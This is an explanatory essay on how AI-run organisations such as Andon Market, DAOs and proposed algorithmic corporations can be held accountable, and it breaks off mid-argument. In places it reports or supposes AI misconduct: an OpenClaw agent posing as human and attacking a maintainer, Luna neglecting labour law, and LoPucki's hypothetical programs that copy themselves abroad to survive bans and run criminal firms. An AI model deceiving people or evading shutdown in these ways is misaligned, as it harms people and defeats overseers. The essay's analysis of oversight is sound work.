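# Accountability of AI-run organisations to donors, regulators and the public

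## What AI-run organisations are and what accountability demands

An AI-run organisation is a business, charity or other body in which one or more AI agents make the ordinary decisions. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as paying a supplier, signing up for a service or writing to a job applicant. One well-documented case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and plans the staff's shifts. Draft laws in Delaware and Argentina would let an agent manage a company outright.

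When donors, regulators and the public hold an ordinary organisation to account, they nearly always rely on a person who made the decision, can explain it, and stands to lose something if the reasons are bad. In an AI-run organisation, a program makes the decision. Some technologists reply that the program's code and every payment it makes can be made public, so nobody has to take a manager's word. Whether that is enough depends largely on what "AI-run" and "accountable" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

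### Who can overrule the AI

For accountability, the useful test of whether an AI agent runs an organisation is who can overrule the agent. The number of tasks it performs doesn't settle this, since payroll software performs many. The cases range from a human board that uses AI, to an owner who leaves management to an AI agent but could still step in, to a system that no person can stop.

A gift card shop registered in the British Virgin Islands is one of the AI-run organisations that have a human board. According to plusmore's press release *An AI built a startup, hired its own team* (2026), the company asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to design a start-up. The model made itself chief executive and set up further agents for finance, compliance, security and other jobs. A human board must approve anything that spends money, adds a feature or addresses the public. If the company's account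 of itself is right, the AI does the staff work and people still make the decisions most likely to cause trouble.

Andon Market is closer to the middle case. Its owner, the start-up Andon Labs, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to open a shop and turn a profit. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise of the company's earlier vending machine as a business with no human input. At the shop, however, a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab's staff, who can intervene, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When Luna recommended dismissing an employee, staff reviewed the decision and carried it out themselves. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs has also had to step in several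 times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees looked out for it. Luna is fairly free to make decisions about stock, such as ceramics and children's books, but much less free to make decisions about employees, so a single organisation can sit at different points on the scale for different decisions.

A system that nobody controls is still mostly a thought experiment. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, imagines a network of agents that buys stakes in a dozen firms in a morning and trades illegally on what it learns, while blockchain technology hides the owners' identities. This network is not strictly uncontrolled, because the people behind it might be able to stop it, but the authorities cannot find them. That distinction hardly matters to a regulator while the trading is happening. It matters later, because investigators may eventually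 identify a hidden owner, whereas some developers have tried to seal an agent in secure hardware so that no owner keeps control.

### Ledgers, smart contracts, DAOs and legal persons

A public ledger is a shared record of transactions, usually a blockchain, that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Bitcoin version works. Specialised users called miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions. Everyone else can check the block, and accepts it only if every transaction in it is valid. Payments don't pass through a bank, and no central authority can reverse them. Users have pseudonymous addresses and nobody checks their identities, so a reader of the ledger can see that one address paid another but not who owns either.

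A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves funds when its conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an organisation whose funds and voting rules are in smart contracts. In the typical DAO that Balietti and colleagues describe, members hold governance tokens. Someone proposes a change, such as a new fee for a lending service, and members vote yes or no, with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, it changes the smart contract. Many DAOs hold the vote on an ordinary website to save transaction fees and record only the result on the blockchain, which makes it possible for organisers not to honour the result.

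The word "autonomous" in the name causes a lot of confusion because it refers to how rules are carried out, while token holders still make the decisions. Automatic execution doesn't make a DAO of this kind AI-run. It would become AI-run if the token holders handed ordinary decisions to an agent, or if agents came to hold enough votes to decide outcomes. Benedict mentions DAO communities that have moved some way in that direction by trying out AI to screen proposals and allocate voting power. Until they go further, experience with DAOs is good evidence of what people do with open ledgers, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone can question a machine's judgement.

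Legal personality is the capacity of an entity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Ordinary companies have it, which gives a person with a grievance something to sue. Discussions of AI-run companies often fail to distinguish the company from the program. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes the Delaware draft as allowing the agent to own assets and file lawsuits. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, instead describes the company as doing those things in its own name, with the AI directing it. Under that arrangement, a claimant could pursue the company's assets without having to show that software can have legal obligations.

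### Bovens's test

People have used "accountability" to mean openness, fairness, efficiency and good government, and a term that broad is nearly useless for judging whether a given organisation is accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens sought a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but later work on AI has adopted his definition.

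The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum has to be somebody in particular, such as a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must be under a formal or informal obligation to come forward, and must give reasons as well as data. The forum must have a chance to ask whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the actor must face possible consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, meaning correction or compensation for a person who has been wronged. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI and adds a further step, updating the system, on the ground that accountability exists to improve future conduct. Somebody has to make that update, so a person or a company is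 still involved even when the software made the decision.

Transparency is one of two things that people readily mistake for accountability. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the site of a tiny venture in which a person set up the accounts, gave an AI agent a prepaid card with $100 on it and stepped back. The agent publicly logs its decisions, spending and mistakes. Bovens would count the log as useful information, but it goes out to whoever happens to visit, and a visitor who objects to an entry has no right to an answer. A customer who has paid $39 for the venture's handbook is better off, with fourteen days to claim a refund, but that small consequence comes from the terms of sale rather than the log.

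Control over an AI-run organisation does not make it accountable either. Benedict proposes that regulators should hold a "kill switch" for autonomous organisations, which might well prevent harm. But Bovens distinguishes accountability from orders, incentives and other means of directing conduct, because these do not require anyone to explain anything. Andon Labs can stop Luna whenever it likes, but that does not mean a dismissed employee can get an explanation from the company. Whoever can overrule an AI is in a position to answer for it, but there may be no one who can make them do so.

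Accountability also requires identifying the actor. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation itself to account as a single body, and another is to start with the person at the top. In an AI-run organisation, the possible actors include the agent, its owner, whoever configured it and the company that trained the underlying model.

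Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements leave nobody who can be held accountable. On their view, being answerable is a status, like a directorship, that institutions confer on those who can justify their conduct and bear consequences. AI systems lack those capacities, so they cannot fill the gap when nobody else is available. The researchers applied their own checklist of twenty warning signs to three public documents about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found seventeen. The material included an incident in which an OpenClaw agent, presenting itself as a human, attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, while its operator remained unidentified. Given how the test was done, the result illustrates their idea but is of little use as a measurement.

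The argument also has less force against organisations than against agents. A company cannot feel remorse or go to prison either, but courts regularly hold companies liable because they have assets to lose and officers to summon. I think Nguyen and colleagues show that the agent cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, but this does not settle whether the organisation it is part of can be.

### What donors, regulators and the public need

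An organisation usually faces several forums at once, each wanting different information and judging by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

Donors often never see the result of their gifts because, unlike customers, they pay for something that someone else receives. So they need to know where the money went, how much of it reached the people it was for, and whether the organisation kept to its stated purpose. If the answers are bad, donors can stop giving, warn others or complain to a regulator, but these steps don't recover money already given. A donor who wants it back needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular complaint before a court.

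Regulators have stronger powers, including fines and the withdrawal of licences, but they need more information before they can use them. Benedict writes that most regulation assumes that the authorities can identify the responsible decision-makers, that they can compel them to obey the law, and that enforcement happens within a known jurisdiction. A regulator therefore needs to know first who is responsible and where they are, and then whether the conduct was lawful. Even if a complete list of payments proved an offence, the regulator would have nobody to fine if the organisation's owner were unknown.

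The public is the most varied group, including employees, customers, neighbours and counterparties (anyone who enters into a transaction with the organisation). They need to know that they are dealing with an AI. Luna interviewed applicants with the camera off, and when one remarked on this, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. News Anyway says only that Luna "did not always conceal" that it was an AI. People also need somewhere to send a complaint and, when a decision goes against them, the reason for it. They can take their custom elsewhere, go to the press or, if they have suffered a legal wrong, sue. Bovens doubted whether panels and interest groups amounted to full accountability, since they often lack any power to judge or sanction. Andon Market's workers are in a stronger position than most of the public because Andon Labs formally employs them, which gives them guaranteed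 pay and the usual legal protections.

### Three kinds of record

"Open records" can mean records of what an organisation paid, what rules it published, or why it took a decision. A public ledger shows the payments, and published code, a charter or a staff policy sets out the rules. There is no agreed way to record the reasons, though the logs of an agent's messages and working are the obvious place to look for them.

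The dismissal at Andon Market shows how far apart these can be. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to the conversation logs, Luna, the agent, had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote after the shop opened, and let the lateness continue for months. It recommended dismissal only after someone at the lab prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Someone with only the payment record and the policy would see that the wages had stopped and that there was a rule about lateness, and would reasonably conclude that Luna had applied its policy. Neither document would show that a person had prompted the review.

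Different audiences need different records. A donor can learn a fair amount from records of payments, but a rejected job applicant has almost no use for them. A regulator needs to compare payments with rules, and will also want the reasons behind decisions whenever the offence depends on knowledge or intent.

### How far such organisations exist, and where opinion divides

At the end of 2026, the known AI-run organisations are few and small, and most have people closely backing them. After five months, Andon Market, a shop Andon Labs set up as an experiment, had a little over $60,000 left of its $100,000, according to etailment. It had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about the same. Landymore (2026) reported in May, in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, that another Andon Labs experiment, a café in Stockholm, had taken in $5,700 and spent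 more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within about a month of opening. Running Unattended ended its second day with no revenue. Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, have raised money for charity, and the start-up HurumoAI has a staff of agents. Delaware's bill is pending until the state legislature returns in January 2027. The losses are weak evidence of what later models could do, and who bears them matters more here. Andon Labs signed Andon Market's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, so the landlord at least knows which company to contact.

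There are broadly three positions on what would make such organisations accountable. The first is that open records are enough, because everyone can check an organisation if nobody can secretly alter its code and payments. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, sets out an elaborate scheme along these lines, using smart contracts, secure hardware and audit trails. The second is that the organisation needs a registered legal form so that the law can settle "where exactly liability lands", as Delaware's secretary of state put it, according to WHYY. The third is that named people must stay answerable whatever the code or the register contains, because only they can give reasons, be questioned about them and suffer for bad ones.

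## The case for open code and public ledgers

The argument that open records are enough developed in work on charities, years before an AI agent could have run one. In 2016 Rhodri Davies, who led a think tank at the Charities Aid Foundation in Britain, published *Block and Tackle*, a paper on using blockchains to create and regulate charities. He argued that much of a charity regulator's work could be done without a regulator, and that some of it might be done better that way.

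### Davies's proposals

In IBTimes' *When will charities become blockchain-based 'trust machines'?*, Davies described a charity as a set of trustees plus documents about what it is and how it will run, and thought all of this could go on a blockchain. A secure online identity would let software check the backgrounds of would-be trustees, and a smart contract would register the charity by tying its documents to those identities. Anyone could see spending as it happened, so charities could stop producing annual reports. These proposals appear in Civil Society's *Blockchain technology could ‘revolutionise’ charity regulation, says report* (2016), and the foundation's summary in Alliance magazine adds that nobody would need to keep a separate register of charities.

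Davies's most ambitious idea was "governance-by-algorithm". At present the authorities set rules and a regulator reprimands charities that break them. He wanted to write the rules into the contracts through which a charity spends its money, so that a payment that broke a rule would fail. One example he gave was a limit on fundraising costs, since charities occasionally cause scandals by holding fundraising events that seem to be an excuse for parties. The system's users would agree the rules among themselves, with some oversight from the courts.

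Davies recognised that this has a drawback. A charity accused of breaking a rule can now justify itself afterwards. In extracts from the paper, published on the donor site Giving Compass, he pointed out that under governance-by-algorithm it would have to argue for a new rule or an exemption before it acted. For example, a relief charity with a coded limit on transport costs might need permission to charter a boat while a flood was still rising. He therefore assumed that the system would need appeals and a way to change the rules. In an earlier paper he had also worried that donors who could track every penny might be put off by seeing their money spent on paperclips rather than doctors.

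By 2017 Davies thought that *Block and Tackle* had not developed these ideas far enough. In *What opportunities does blockchain offer?*, he imagined networks of donors who would choose projects together through a DAO and follow each gift to the beneficiary. Charities would be reduced to curators and might eventually disappear. The only job left for experts would be to confirm that results had happened when a contract paid for them, because a blockchain is only a ledger.

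Davies (2022) later brought AI into the discussion in *Would AI be good or bad for philanthropy?*, an essay for NPC, a British charity that advises on philanthropy. He considered what he called "philgorithms", which would match data on where need is greatest with data on which interventions work, perhaps with no human deciding who gets the money. Combining these with a DAO's treasury would create an AI-run charity, in which the algorithm chooses the recipients and the contract pays them. Davies did not recommend this. He expected "centaur philanthropy", in which people and machines make grants together, as human and computer partners had sometimes beaten computers at chess.

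### How a gift moves through a treasury contract

*Regulating the Decentralised Autonomous Organisation* (Picton and Shillito, 2023) mentions the common comparison of smart contracts to vending machines, which release a drink automatically when someone puts in a coin. A charity's treasury contract works the same way, with more conditions.

Suppose a charity builds school kitchens and keeps its money in such a contract. A donor sends $100 to the contract's address, and the ledger records the amount, the time and the address it came from. The charity's manager, which could be an AI agent, then submits a proposal to pay $2,000 to a particular builder. The contract checks the proposal against its rule, which might require a majority vote of the donors or only that the builder be on an approved list. If the proposal passes, the contract sends the money without anyone signing a cheque, and nobody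 can secretly send it elsewhere. Anyone can then look up the gift, the proposal, the votes and the payment without asking the charity.

The $100 mixes with everyone else's gifts in the treasury, so the donor can follow the fund's spending but can't tell which kitchen the $100 paid for. An escrow contract avoids this by holding the money for one project until a condition is met and returning it if the condition fails.

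*Towards a Decentralized Autonomous Governance Model to Improve Governance of Charities* (Dosso, Senyo and Tingbani, 2024) gives the fullest description of escrow for charities. In its model, trustees first check that a proposed project is legitimate and set its terms, such as how long it will run and who may benefit. Donors then vote on the projects and lock their contributions in escrow. If a $10,000 kitchen project raises only $7,000, the contract refunds everybody. If it reaches its target and the donors agree, the contract releases the money. The recipient must upload receipts, pictures or videos showing how it spent the money, and donors check these before the contract pays for the next stage.

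Escrow is important to the case because it lets donors impose a consequence. An ordinary donor who is unhappy with a charity can refuse to give again but rarely gets the last gift back. With staged payments, the charity has to satisfy its donors to receive the rest of the money. That goes a long way towards meeting Bovens's test. The donors can't compel the manager to answer a question, but a manager that needs $6,000 to finish a kitchen has a good reason to answer.

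### Limits that an AI manager cannot exceed

Davies's preference for preventing breaches over punishing them suits AI managers particularly well. Fear of dismissal or prison may keep a human treasurer honest, but nobody can rely on punishment to deter an AI agent. A contract that blocks improper payments works whether or not the agent can be deterred.

On most blockchains, anyone who has an account's private key, a secret number that works like a password, can spend everything in the account. Giving an agent the key to a charity's main account would therefore be reckless. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to give an agent less power. An Ethereum upgrade lets an ordinary account temporarily take on a contract's code, so that the agent acts with limited authority that the owner can withdraw. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digital mandates that limit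 how much an agent may spend on a user's behalf.

The kitchen charity's contract might let the agent pay only approved builders, up to $2,000 at a time and $10,000 a month. Anything larger would go to a vote. If somebody tricked the agent into proposing a $50,000 payment to a stranger, the contract would block it, however persuasive the agent's reasons. These limits hold only as long as nobody can change the contract.

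A prepaid card can also cap an agent's spending, and Running Unattended, the small business described earlier, used one with $100 on it. But outsiders have to trust the owner about a card's limit, and they wouldn't know if the owner topped it up. Donors can read the limit in a public contract before they give. Neither a card nor a contract makes the agent spend sensibly within its limit, and an agent could waste $10,000 a month on badly built kitchens without breaking any rules.

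### What donors would gain over annual accounts

Supporters can reasonably ask critics to compare open ledgers with what donors have now. CIVICUS's *When blockchain meets civil society* cites a 2012 estimate by Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, that corruption had kept up to 30 per cent of foreign aid from its recipients, a loss that ordinary reporting had evidently not prevented.

A public ledger shows a payment within minutes. With annual accounts that run from January to December, someone who gives to a charity in January will wait at least a year for accounts that cover the gift, and by then the charity has probably spent it. A ledger also lists each payment, while accounts add up spending under headings such as staff or grants. But accounts usually come with some explanation of what the money was for, whereas a ledger entry may give only an amount, a time and two pseudonymous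 addresses.

A dishonest treasurer can leave a payment out of ordinary accounts or change its date, but doing either on a public ledger is close to impossible. A treasurer who invents a supplier and pays it can still deceive readers of both. The ledger will show a real payment for a kitchen that doesn't exist, which is why Davies wanted people to confirm results.

Shen and colleagues show what outsiders can learn from a public ledger. They examined x402, a system that lets software pay for online services, on one blockchain, Base. Payments in December 2025 came to about $108,700, nearly all of it on a single day. By following the money from address to address, the researchers found a payment of $9,997 that split in half at each step, as the recipients passed on almost everything they received. At least 42 per cent of that day's total was the same dollars counted again, so the payments were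 weaker evidence of a real market than they first appeared. The researchers could not have traced the money through private bank accounts, but on a public ledger they needed no subpoena and no help from the senders.

### How much of the evidence comes from working charities

DAOs manage tens of billions of dollars in assets, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), but their charitable uses are much smaller. The World Economic Forum's *DAOs for Impact* (2023), which draws on interviews with leaders of DAOs that have social aims, describes these organisations as relatively small and troubled by operational, governance and legal obstacles.

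Big Green, a food non-profit, set up a DAO whose members vote on grants to other non-profits. According to the Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy, the founding members put up the first money, so at that stage the project had not tested whether outside donors could hold it to account. CIVICUS reports that the World Food Programme worked with the UN's refugee agency to verify transfers in Jordan's Azraq refugee camp using a blockchain and biometric registration data. Because two UN bodies ran that system and anyone with a complaint knew whose it was, it is better evidence for blockchain bookkeeping than for the claim that records can replace responsible managers.

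Dosso and colleagues built their escrow model on a systematic review of research published between 2016 and 2022. They searched four academic databases with ten keywords about DAOs and thirteen about charity, and found 2,933 papers. They removed duplicates, papers in other languages, book chapters, conference proceedings and reports from outside academic publishing, which left 750. After reading the abstracts, they kept 29. Fourteen evaluated DAOs for charitable purposes, thirteen looked at other uses of blockchain in charity, and two looked at other decentralised methods of governance.

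The reviewers sorted the 29 studies by the benefit they emphasised. Thirteen recommended automating charity projects, seven stressed participation by all members, five said that donors would learn more about what beneficiaries need, and four discussed giving donors more power. These figures show what researchers hope for. The review doesn't separate charities already operating from designs on paper, and it left out conference proceedings and practitioners' reports, which probably excluded many accounts of trials and prototypes. So the 29 studies can't show how often a charity DAO has caught or prevented misuse of funds.

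Parts of the review are also too trusting. It repeats a claim that automation by smart contract is almost completely hack-proof, although hackers had already attacked The DAO, the first prominent organisation of its kind, in 2016. It also describes quadratic voting backwards, saying that two tokens give four votes. In the usual version, two votes require four tokens, which weakens large holders instead of strengthening them. The review's worry about rich donors is still sound, because under the ordinary rule of one vote per token, a donor with most of the tokens can choose every project.

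Dosso and colleagues are more cautious about the law. Only seven of the 29 studies they reviewed called for more work on how regulation should treat DAOs, and they warn that without that work, applying the law to mismanagement would be extremely difficult. They therefore want to keep traditional charities, which governments already recognise and monitor. Their model automates payments, but it also relies on trustees to vet projects, donors to check receipts, and a regulated charity to answer for misconduct. It therefore gives less support than the automatic payments suggest to the claim that open records are enough.

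In *Beyond the Black Box*, the same researchers later explored donors' perceptions of charitable DAOs that use non-fungible tokens, which are unique digital certificates of ownership (Dosso, Senyo and Tingbani, 2025). They started from the theory that people trust institutions such as charities partly because the law recognises them, and asked what might restore that trust after cases of fraud. They identified four features that may help: creating value together through the DAO, new forms of collaboration, transparency built into the design, and the building of trust. This gives some reason to think openness could attract donors. But donors' perceptions are weak evidence about accountability, because a donor who learns that a charity's ledger is public may trust the charity more without ever reading the ledger.

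### AI agents that check whether decisions are carried out

A public ledger does little good if nobody has time to follow it. Shen and colleagues describe how AI agents could do that job. An agent would read a proposal that members had approved, watch the relevant contracts and balances, and compare the two. If members had voted to pay a builder $2,000 and the treasury paid $3,000, the agent would alert the members or an oversight body. It could also set off a response agreed in advance, such as freezing further payments.

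Such an agent has little to do where a contract carries out a vote automatically, since the contract would have sent the right amount anyway. Monitoring would be more useful in DAOs that hold their votes off the blockchain. It would be more useful still if the agent could check whether the builder had built anything, but that would require evidence from outside the ledger.

Nobody seems to be using AI for this kind of monitoring yet. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects that combine AI and blockchains and have a traded token, using data up to 1 September 2026, and found none that reported such monitoring in production. Only ten described agents as taking part in governance at all. Far more often, "governance" meant that token buyers could vote. The researchers also found 441 projects with public code but no token, which they did not classify in this way, so they may have missed some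 monitoring. Still, AI monitoring is only a proposal for now, and supporters of open records can't count it as a safeguard.

### What the position has to show

Open records come closest to being enough when an organisation does something simple. A fund that collects money, holds a vote and pays approved recipients does most of its work on the ledger, so its donors can see nearly everything they need. A charity that also hires cooks, chooses which schools get a kitchen and handles complaints does much of its work off the ledger. Defenders of open records would have to show that the charity's records cover the conduct people care about, and that its published contract governs what it does in practice.

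When an AI manages the organisation, the contract shows the limits on the agent's spending, but it doesn't show why the agent preferred one builder to another. Davies (2024), in *Guided Choices*, notes that many experts no longer think transparency by itself is a useful goal for algorithms, because seeing an algorithm's inner workings doesn't help most users understand it. Annual accounts don't explain a human manager's choices either, but donors and regulators can ask the manager about them.

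Advocates of open code and public ledgers must also show that somebody competent will read the records, and that readers can get any problems they find corrected. Escrow gives donors a partial remedy, since they can withhold the next payment, but it doesn't help a school that the agent unfairly passed over, because the school has no tokens and no money in the contract.

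## The case for giving AI-run organisations legal personality

Suppose the AI agent running the school-kitchen charity hires a builder, who finishes the kitchen but isn't paid. Anyone could see from the ledger that the charity hadn't paid, but that wouldn't make it pay. If the charity is a legal person, the builder can sue it by name, and a court can take the money owed from its assets. Supporters of legal personality think open records lack this means of enforcement. They don't have to claim that software deserves rights or understands its duties.

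Supporters of legal personality disagree about whether a human has to own the organisation. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company that nobody owns. Under a more recent proposal, an "algorithmic corporation" would always have a human owner on record.

### The company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American type of company whose owners, called members, don't normally have to pay its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it is run. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) explains how a founder could turn an LLC into a legal shell for software.

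The founder files the usual papers with a state and becomes the LLC's only member. The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that requires it to act according to a particular program's output, and transfers to it the machines the program needs and any rights in the software. Finally, the founder withdraws, leaving a company that has no members but is still bound by the agreement to follow the program.

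If the program decides to lease a van, the operating agreement makes that the LLC's decision, so the LLC owes the rent. The program can be simple. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern, Burri and colleagues imagine a rich founder who wants to preserve an archive for ever and trusts software more than a board to do it. They also suggest a non-profit that awards grants by applying fixed rules to the decisions of a crowd.

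Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA and a strong critic of the idea, acknowledges that charities often fail to carry out donors' instructions and that a program might follow them more closely. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, still concludes that nobody should be allowed to experiment with companies run by programs. A donor whose instructions turned out badly would also have no trustee to ask to change them.

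Bayern stresses that a zero-member company is still subject to the law. Regulators can restrict it, people can sue it, and the state can apply to dissolve it. The program would have to respond to a lawsuit or lose by default, so he suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The lawyer could file a defence to the builder's claim, but might not know any better than the builder why the program had refused to pay. Such a company can face consequences, as Bovens's test requires, but there may be nobody who can give the explanation that the test also requires.

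### Whether a court would accept it

Lawyers dispute the step in which the founder leaves. Matt Scherer argued in the *Nevada Law Journal* that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, partly because New York's statute defines one as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions. New York allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days, or for another period set in its operating agreement. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit.

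The wording of these provisions gives Bayern a respectable argument, but they mostly serve more ordinary purposes. Some let people form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until they are needed. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one run by software. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the New York statute and of a widely used model statute questionable.

Bayern also suggests a way round the problem, in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC then has one member and no human members, and LoPucki accepts that this version could work. Another option is to keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, in which 990 must agree to any change. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, the other 980 can never change anything.

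Bayern's 2019 essay discusses a court challenge only as a hypothetical. In his example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. He asks how the neighbours have been wronged and what a court would do with the house if it dissolved the company. He expects judges to be reluctant to undo completed deals over a formality. The prediction is sensible, but he based it on his reading of the statutes and the history of company law, and he cited no ruling on a company of this kind.

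LoPucki tested a related point by forming a Delaware corporation whose charter said that it had no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware's secretary of state granted the charter. So an official will register a corporation without a human director, but registration doesn't settle what happens when somebody sues.

Bayern's argument needs to hold in only one state, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Founders could pick the most permissive state and do business in the others. The idea has less support in Germany, where lawyers have debated memberless companies since 1915. According to Bayern and colleagues, most now think that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

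### Why LoPucki thinks criminals would gain most

According to LoPucki, a company would give a criminal program a lawful identity. A program that locks people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin can commit the crime without any legal identity, but it would have trouble opening a bank account or spending the money on property. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud and might be discovered. The company could also hire people to attend meetings and sign documents.

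Bayern had already argued in 2015 that giving AI-run organisations legal personality adds little to the danger, because a program can do the same things with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human restrains the program. People can go to prison, their friends and relatives may object, and even quite ruthless people usually have limits. A program can't be imprisoned and might have no limits.

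A program that runs a company can also copy itself. If a court closes one company, an identical company in another country can carry on. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each 90 per cent likely to ban such companies, and says that a program with a company in each could be expected to survive in one. One is the average number of survivors. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be about 65 per cent, which is still high enough to concern anyone relying on a ban.

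Bayern has not fully answered this objection. In his 2019 essay, which is mainly a reply to Scherer, he mentions LoPucki's fear for the survival of the human race but leaves the benefits and dangers of autonomous companies "for another time". His closest reply is that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, for example to obscure who owns property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd. He thinks the law should deal with the harm rather than the form of the company. He adds that a ban would be very hard to enforce because a promoter could always give the state a false member's name.

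This is a good reply in a case like the unpaid builder's, where a judgment against the company's assets would get the builder paid. It is much weaker if the program has already moved the money to a copy of itself abroad. However, LoPucki's most alarming case, a program that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through shell companies, is imaginary. He shows what a company without human controllers could do for a criminal, but not how often criminals would prefer one to an ordinary shell company they control.

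### The algorithmic corporation

The Institute for Law and AI published the newer proposal, *How to Count AIs* by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in 2026. It begins with the example of a person who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap AI agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the AI that approved the connection.

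The story raises two problems of identity. The "thin" problem is finding the human behind an AI's act. The "thick" problem is working out which AIs count as a single actor, with the same goals over time. To explain why thick identity matters, Arbel and colleagues describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing Anna won't improve Betty's behaviour. A court that penalised the wrong group of AIs would make the same mistake.

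The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. To act for it, an AI would have to present a digital credential, which the other party would check against a public registry. The owner would give a master key to a managing AI, which could then grant narrower permissions, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100. Any act with a valid credential would count as the company's own, so an A-corp could not get out of a contract by blaming a rogue agent.

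Human ownership solves the thin problem. In the internet case, investigators would follow the credential back to the master key, then to the company, then to its owner. The owner would usually risk only the money invested in the company, although courts can hold owners liable for more in some cases, such as when the company is a cover for fraud. Being able to trace the owner would help a regulator more than a ledger of pseudonymous addresses does. Arbel and colleagues advise against using a blockchain because they want the state to know who is behind each company.

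They are less clear about what the public would know. They say founders would have to disclose who owns an A-corp, and a change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. Later they compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can check without learning the customer's identity unless there is a legal process. A regulator could probably work with either arrangement, but a donor deciding whether to trust an AI-run charity would want its owners disclosed.

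Control of resources is supposed to solve the thick problem. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. The managing AI therefore has a reason to share power only with AIs that have the same goals. For example, if it is booking a traveller's flight to Istanbul and another AI wants to send the traveller to Copenhagen, it might let that AI look up taxis to the airport but not pay for the flight. An A-corp that gives its master key to an AI with different goals will waste its money and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like one actor, so courts would not need to know how many AIs were inside.

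### Whether losing money would deter an AI

All this depends on AIs responding to incentives. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already change their plans when a tool is missing or a machine is slow, and that a fine that takes away the money for a task is a similar obstacle. They don't claim that an AI fears a fine. For sceptics, they built an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties.

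The simulation is reasonable evidence that a model can take a penalty into account when a scenario presents one. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave while running a real business for months, where a lawsuit may arrive long after the decision that caused it. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, lost track of an attendance policy it had written, and an agent that does this may also lose track of the risk of being sued.

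The threat also works only while the AI has something to lose. An agent that must spend a relief fund by December has little reason to worry about a judgment in January. The idea that badly run A-corps will fail has a similar weakness, because their owners can keep them running. Andon Labs runs its shop as an experiment, so it may have good reasons to keep it open at a loss.

Arbel and colleagues say their analysis reverses LoPucki's, but the two analyses partly concern different things. LoPucki's warning is about companies that no human controls, whereas every A-corp would have a human owner whom the authorities could find. They do differ about deterrence. LoPucki thinks a penalty may change a program's methods but can never deter it from its goal. Arbel and colleagues could accept that, since for most purposes it would be enough if penalties led the program to choose lawful methods.

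Copying is harder to deal with. Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy starts with no money unless the original gives up some of its own, and that sellers of computing power would prefer customers they can sue. But they concede that voluntary registration won't be enough. A money launderer and a customer may both prefer secrecy, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. They therefore think the law should eventually require AI agents to carry credentials when they act publicly, require businesses to check them, and punish those who don't. Much of the accountability in their scheme would come from these compulsory checks, with legal personality providing an entity for the checks to identify.

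### Whether refusal drives AI-run organisations offshore

John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, makes a more practical argument. He claims that if a government refuses AI-run organisations a legal form, the activity will move offshore and become anonymous, leaving the government with less control than if it had allowed them.

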